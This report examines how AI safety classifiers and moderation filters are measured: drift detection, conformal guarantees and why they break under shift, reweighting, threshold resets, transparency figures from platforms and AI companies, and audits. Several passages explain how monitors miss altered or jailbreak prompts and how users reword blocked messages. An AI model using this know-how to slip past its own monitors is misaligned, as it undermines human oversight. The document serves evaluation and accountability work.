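*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with its earlier ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 90% of the earlier scores were below 0.2 but only 60% of the latest ones are, the gap at that point is 30 percentage points. The software raises an alarm when the largest gap exceeds a limit.

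Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or real jailbreaks. Four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 repetitions gave 800 cases. Leong counted a detection as valid if the alarm came after the change and a parallel stream without any change set off no alarm. Of the 800 cases, 694 (86.8%) met this standard. The software eventually raised an alarm in every case, so the other 106 failed because of premature or false alarms, not missed changes. Depending on the classifier, 2% to 9.5% of the unchanged streams set off an alarm.

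Real shifts would be much harder to detect. The new prompts were mostly harmful and replaced all the harmless ones, so the test shows that the software can detect a large change in scores, but not that it can detect a loss of accuracy. In a simulation where only some of the prompts were new, they had to make up about 20% of the stream before the software detected them at least 80% of the time. A method that adds up small deviations over time needed only 4%, but took about 930 prompts. Both percentages are far larger than the changes that matter when harm is rare. If the number of harmful messages in the 10-million-message example rose tenfold, only 0.09% of the traffic would change.

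False alarms are also more common with varied traffic. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate of one classifier's monitor rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the limit using a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Tuning a detector that compares inputs or scores would not help with a change like Xiaohongshu's. The posts were the same before and after the policy revision, so any classifier would have given them the same scores both times. With new slang, a detector that checks the text may detect an unfamiliar word, but if the classifier gives the new insult a low score, the distribution of scores looks normal. Leong saw this with a small set of altered prompts that the classifier wrongly scored as harmless. The monitor of that classifier's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

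### What a conformal guarantee promises

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee about errors. The best known, conformal prediction, works with any classifier, however poor. To apply it to a filter, an operator could collect 999 harmful messages that played no part in training, rank them by score, and set the threshold at the 50th-lowest score. If the next harmful message comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses it only if it ranks among the lowest 50, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%.

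The guarantee doesn't require calibrated scores. Even a bad classifier will miss at most 5% of harmful messages on average, but its threshold will be so low that it flags many harmless ones. The 5% is averaged over all harmful messages, so the filter could still miss 30% of the threats in one dialect. It is also averaged over possible samples of 999 messages, so an unlucky sample can give a somewhat higher miss rate.

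The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the new message is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) points out that this no longer holds if the data drift over time. Once people start using insults that the classifier scores low, the theorem no longer applies, and new harmful messages will land in the lowest 50 places more than 5% of the time. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) carried a related guarantee over from one dataset to another without adjusting it, and the error rate exceeded the promised limit in 14 of 16 cases.

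Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, found the same weakness in certified selective prediction. Their system answers only when it is confident enough, and they use a labelled sample to certify that at least 90% of its answers are correct. They tested the system on several tasks, including comment moderation, but studied the effect of a shift in the data only on sorting customer requests by purpose. Some requests fit none of the purposes, so any answer to them is wrong. These made up 6.25% of the original pool. When the researchers raised the share to 30%, only 75.3% of the system's answers were correct.

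### Repairs and what they cost

Reweighting corrects for a change in the mix of inputs without new labels. Suppose a filter catches 98% of short harmful messages and 60% of long ones. On a test set of 1,000 harmful messages, of which 10% are long, its recall is 94.2%. If half of the harmful messages are now long, the operator can count each long example five times as much and each short one 0.56 times as much, which gives a recall of 79%. This estimate is less certain because it depends heavily on the 100 long examples. It is about as precise as an estimate from 360 equally weighted messages.

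The same weights can restore a conformal guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) proves this for cases where only the inputs have changed and the operator knows how much more or less common each kind has become. In practice, the operator has to estimate those changes. Leong trained a small classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using the hundreds or thousands of numbers that each safety classifier uses to represent a text. For three of the four safety classifiers, the small classifier separated old from new perfectly and gave practically every old example the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had no effect. Compressing each text's representation to 32 numbers helped in the two cases Leong reports. With Llama Guard, the set of labels the method allowed included the true one for 88.5% of jailbreak prompts, up from 55.5% and close to the 90% target.

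Priye and colleagues' results show how much a repair can cost even when it works.

| Change | Repair | Precision | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with the exact shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Some confident answers become wrong (5% setting) | Fresh labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
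| Some confident answers become wrong (10% setting) | Fresh labels | no certificate | 0% |

In the last two rows, the requests stayed the same, but some answers that had been correct now counted as errors. Weights based on the inputs can't correct this, so the researchers needed new labels. Even a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic was slow to detect the change. With a milder change of this kind, at the 2.5% setting, it raised an alarm within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of cases.

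A system can lower its error rate by abstaining, which means leaving some requests unanswered. If a share μ of all decisions would be wrong and the target error rate is α, any method must abstain on at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of them. With 24% wrong and a target of 5%, that is 20%. Out of 100 decisions, the system would have to drop 20 that were all wrong, leaving 4 errors in 80. A real system also drops some correct decisions, so it has to abstain more often. In moderation, abstaining usually means sending the message to a human reviewer, and a fifth of all messages would be more than any review team could handle.

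Resetting the threshold is the easiest fix after a model update. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each new model and chose the threshold that flagged 1% of them. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the false positive rate back to within about 2% of its target. It doesn't restore recall, which in the worst case fell from 40% before the update to 35% after the reset. The stored prompts also all have to be harmless. When ten of the highest-scoring harmful prompts were among the 1,000, the new threshold was so high that the filter caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

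An operator without stored prompts could choose the threshold that keeps the flag rate on live traffic constant, but this works poorly if the share of harmful prompts also changes. When that share rose from 1% to 5%, recall fell to between 21% and 32%, because the filter still flagged the same share of traffic even though five times as many prompts were harmful.

If the meaning of harm has changed, the operator needs fresh labels and usually has to retrain the classifier. Lu and colleagues avoid retraining by using a version of the nearest-neighbour method. Their system finds up to 16 similar posts in a library of labelled cases, and each one that is similar enough counts as a vote for its current label. After the policy revision, the researchers relabelled the library, and average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. People still had to decide on the new labels, and the fine-tuned model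 in the comparison apparently never received them.

Retraining can fix the most, but it is also the most expensive option. Kramár and colleagues found that training a probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) also warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model adapts to new policies and threats but gets worse at what it used to do well. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) recommends retraining safety classifiers with every update of the underlying model, because small simulated disturbances to the features made its classifiers fail while their confidence stayed high. But the real updates in Shire and Kim's study mostly preserved the ranking, so a company could reasonably check the ranking first and retrain only if it has got worse.

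### How a filter changes its own data

Even if language and policy don't change, a filter changes the traffic it receives, because people react to being blocked. Suppose the filter catches 950 of 1,000 harmful messages, and the sender of each blocked message tries twice more in different words. If the filter catches 70% of these 1,900 new attempts, it catches 2,280 of 2,900 harmful messages in total. Its recall has fallen from 95% to 79%, and prevalence has almost tripled. If the senders give up instead, prevalence and precision both fall.

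Harmless users adapt too, which can distort the next training set. Imagine 1,000 messages that contain the word "shoot", of which 100 are threats and 900 are about photography. After a few blocked messages, half of the photographers write "take pictures" instead. The share of threats among messages with "shoot" rises from 10% to 18%. A classifier retrained on this traffic will give the word more weight and block more of the remaining photographers, so more of them will avoid the word.

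Blocked content can also disappear before anyone can learn from it. Reddit removes moderated comments soon after people post them, so researchers who wanted to train classifiers on removed comments had to save every comment as it appeared and check 24 hours later which were gone. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) used 2.8 million removed comments collected this way. A company that retrains a filter only on the messages that got through would have few examples of the harm its old filter caught best, and the new filter might miss that harm.

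This feedback also undermines the standard reweighting method. The method assumes that the new mix of inputs is independent of the data used to set the threshold. With a filter, those data determine the threshold, the threshold determines who gets blocked, and the blocked users change what they send. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls this "feedback covariate shift". Corrections exist, but they require a model of how the new inputs depend on the old data, and a company rarely knows how its users will respond to a block.

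## What error rates are published, and can outsiders check them?

The company that runs a filter has nearly everything needed to measure its errors, including the messages and the scores. Outsiders mostly depend on the figures it publishes. EU law requires online platforms to publish some error figures, while AI companies largely decide for themselves which figures to publish.

### What the Digital Services Act asks for

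The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services, apart from most small ones, to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report twice a year and give separate figures for each official EU language. At first, each company could decide what accuracy meant. Davy calls the resulting information "essentially meaningless" in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*.

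The European Commission's template in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires companies to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each classifier or other moderation system, and to describe how they calculated them. Very large platforms first had to use it for the period from July to December 2025.

The instructions ask for all three figures "for automatically removed content". A company can calculate precision from that content alone, but recall also depends on the posts that its system wrongly left up. Each company therefore has to decide where to look for those posts.

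### What the platforms reported

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports from eight social media platforms. All eight gave an overall recall. The last column of the table below is not in the reports, but it follows from the other three. If accuracy is A, precision P and recall R, the share of rule-breaking items in the content tested must be

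π = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R / P)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | at most 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
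| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Rule-breaking posts don't make up three quarters of all posts on X, so X presumably tested its system on content that someone had already flagged or removed. Pinterest and TikTok presumably did the same. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems acted on 93.8% of TikTok's violating content without prior human review, which is the same number as the recall in the table. If these are the same figure, TikTok probably counted only the violations it found, and the true recall is lower because of the selective labels problem described in the eighth section.

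Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures can't all describe the same set of decisions, because a filter with that precision and recall would have an accuracy of at least 89%. The figures may be averages over different systems or countries.

A filter that flagged nothing would match YouTube's accuracy of 98.92% if about 1.1% of items broke the rules. A recall of 0.15% is so low that it may reflect an unusual definition rather than a useless filter. Facebook's recall of 52% is far below X's 98.65%, but Facebook seems to have searched for misses in mostly harmless content, which is a much harder test. Ranking the platforms by these recall figures would favour those that looked for misses in the fewest places.

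Even one company's figures can differ. Meta's global precision for the third quarter of 2025 was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, compared with 96% and 97% in its EU figures. The EU figures cover automated moderation, while the global ones cover removals more generally.

The figures by language are less complete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. LinkedIn covered 22, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their figures down by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

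Outsiders can compare the reports with a public EU database in which platforms must record each decision to restrict a user's content. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, but the database held only 170,000. For Facebook, the two counts differed by about 7%. X marked nearly all its database entries as not automated, although it had made the decisions almost instantly. Outsiders can find contradictory counts this way, but they can't measure precision or recall, because the database doesn't include the posts and nobody outside the company can relabel a sample.

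Appeals give outsiders a little evidence about error rates. Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Davy noticed that the number of appeals stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that wrongful removals rose, but doesn't show by how much. The European Commission reports that users have won 30% of 165 million appeals across all platforms since the Digital Services Act took effect. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they resolved. Neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole, since people choose which decisions to contest.

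### Scanning private messages for child abuse

A temporary exemption from EU privacy law lets messaging services scan for child sexual abuse material. Services that do so must report their errors, which the law defines as false positives. The second official review of these data, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), covers five companies.

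| Company | Error rate, 2023 | Error rate, 2024 | How the company calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | flagged items that reviewers didn't confirm, divided by all flagged items |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | items restored, divided by items acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | account actions reversed, divided by appeals |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | flagged cases on which moderators took no action |
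| Microsoft | none | none | too little data |

LinkedIn divided reversals by appeals, but it had none of either, so its method gave no error rate. The same method would put Meta's rate for 2023 at 4.6% (11,600 reversals out of 254,500 appeals), 14 times the rate Meta reported. Google's figure covers only matches with known images. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reported on new images and grooming, which are much harder to recognise. None of these figures includes material that the systems missed.

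These figures aren't false positive rates in the strict sense either, because nobody divided the errors by the number of harmless messages. Microsoft scanned 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and identified about 32,000 as abuse material. If all of those had been mistakes, its false positive rate would have been about 1 in 370,000, which is a rough upper limit. Its precision, the share of flagged items that really were abuse material, could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

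The review itself confuses precision with the false positive rate. It cites a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn that can be set to a precision of 99%, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". By the formula in the second section, both figures can be true only if at least 9% of the images tested show abuse. If abuse were as rare as in Microsoft's data, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce more than 360 false flags for every correct one.

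The review also quotes an estimate that PhotoDNA, the matching software described in the fourth section, has a false positive rate of at most 1 in 50 billion. At that rate, Google would have had to scan about 500 billion harmless images to produce its ten unconfirmed flags in 2024. Google may use other software, and some errors probably come from entries that don't belong in the database. A test of chance matches wouldn't reveal those errors.

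The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to determine definitively whether the scanning was proportionate, though it found no indication that it was disproportionate. Its first review, in 2023, had already found the companies' data hard to compare. Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026) reports that in March 2026 more than 800 scientists and researchers wrote to the European Parliament that current systems produce too many false positives and false negatives to be reliable for hundreds of millions of users. The published error data are insufficient to test that claim.

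The exemption lapsed on April 3, 2026. CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* reports that the EU renewed it on July 23 until April 2028, this time leaving out encrypted messaging services. Negotiators still disagreed that summer about the permanent law, including whether scanning should be mandatory, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*.

### What AI companies disclose

AI companies' figures differ even in what they count.

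| Published figure | Counted per | What a comparison would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch | session | messages per session |
| The filter built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 0.05% of queries | query | share of flags that were correct |
| Fable 5's biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in August 2026 | change since launch | the rate at launch |
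| OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 had a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity | case in a private test set | number of cases and false positive rate |
| About 8.6 in 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers would break the harassment policy | conversation turn | share that filters would stop |

The first two figures seem to differ by a factor of 100. But if a filter flags 0.05% of messages independently of each other, the share of sessions with at least one flag is

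1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ

where n is the number of messages in a session. With five messages, that is 0.25%. With 100 messages, which is plausible for a long programming task, it is 4.9%. The same filter could therefore truthfully be described as interrupting 1 message in 2,000 or 1 session in 20. In practice flags cluster, because someone working on a sensitive topic sets off the filter repeatedly. If they came in groups of ten, the filter would interrupt only about 0.5% of the 100-message sessions. Converting one rate into the other requires both the length of sessions and the degree of clustering.

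A relative reduction doesn't show what the rate was before or after a change. A fall of 85% could mean a drop from 4% of sessions to 0.6%, or from 0.4% to 0.06%. Anthropic announced the August change without stating either rate.

The harassment figure comes from a forecast and describes the model without its filters. OpenAI took past conversations with the older GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final answer to each, and labelled the results automatically. When it tested the method by having GPT-5.5 rewrite its own answers, the forecast rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones. This test makes the harassment figure the best defined in the table, but OpenAI warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare violations. If the labeller wrongly flagged 5 harmless answers in 100,000, these errors would account for more than half of the reported 8.6 per 100,000.

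### What outside testers can measure

Before GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI let four private red-teaming organisations attack its safeguards. They could see about as much of the monitor's workings as Britain's AI Security Institute could. But a successful jailbreak proves only that recall is below 100%, and searching for jailbreaks doesn't measure false positives. The testers also depended on OpenAI for access, and the company summarised their findings in its own safety report.

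SecureBio's biology questions can measure both kinds of error, but they cover only a few hundred prompts and don't separate the filter's refusals from the model's own.

Benchmarks of ability unexpectedly became a third kind of check. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes what happened when independent organisations tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its filters blocked many test questions or sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so the scores partly measured the filters. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis counted Opus's answers, which made up about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores:

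| Test | Opus 4.8 answers blocked questions | Blocked questions count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, an overall score | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On the science test, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th, though the overall index barely changed. Outsiders can use the drop in score to estimate the filter's errors. A blocked question can lower the score only if Opus answered it correctly, so the filter must have blocked at least 38% of the questions. Nearly all of those blocks were presumably false positives, since these are exam questions.

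On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the filters diverted to Opus. The diverted tasks were different and may have been harder, so the filters didn't necessarily lower the pass rate by 5.2 percentage points. The software recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so a tester who didn't search the logs could have credited Fable 5 with Opus's work.

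The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions on an Anthropic model because Anthropic would have stored them for 30 days. Anthropic stores data partly to find its filters' false positives, but in this case the policy also prevented an outside test.

Such results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic retrained the biology filter in August, so it could now block a much smaller share of the same science questions.

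### Secrecy and independent audits

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. An attacker who knows the exact policy wording, the threshold and the test prompts can practice attacks on a copy of the filter. Publishing test prompts also lets developers train on them. OpenAI therefore publishes only a summary of its internal safeguards report and shares its scenarios for new biological threats with selected outsiders.

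Even summary figures can help attackers if they are detailed enough. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish recall by language, and a scammer could use those figures to find the language a platform filters worst.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the size of a test set, the definition of an error, or the overall false positive rate. OpenAI has already disclosed that its cybersecurity monitor missed about a fifth of its test cases. Publishing the number of cases would help readers judge that figure and would hardly help an attacker.

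Companies also have an incentive to choose measures that make them look good. In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook asked it to publish precision and recall, which it already used internally. Its answer was noncommittal, according to Davy, and Meta first published global precision figures in December 2025. An auditor bound by confidentiality could examine the prompts and labels and publish only the results. The access OpenAI gave its testers shows that this is practical, although they were looking for jailbreaks, not checking its statistics.

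The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to have a yearly independent audit. KPMG (2026) found that the share of positive audit opinions rose from 72% to 79% in the second year, while the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These opinions cover compliance with legal duties, and a platform can comply with a duty to report recall while measuring it badly. The audits also came before the first reports that used the new template. Davy found that the initial audits barely addressed how to measure whether moderation works.

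Illinois passed the first U.S. state law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The only federal arrangement is a voluntary agreement with the White House, under which six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. It is not yet clear whether auditors under either arrangement will measure a filter's recall or false positive rate.
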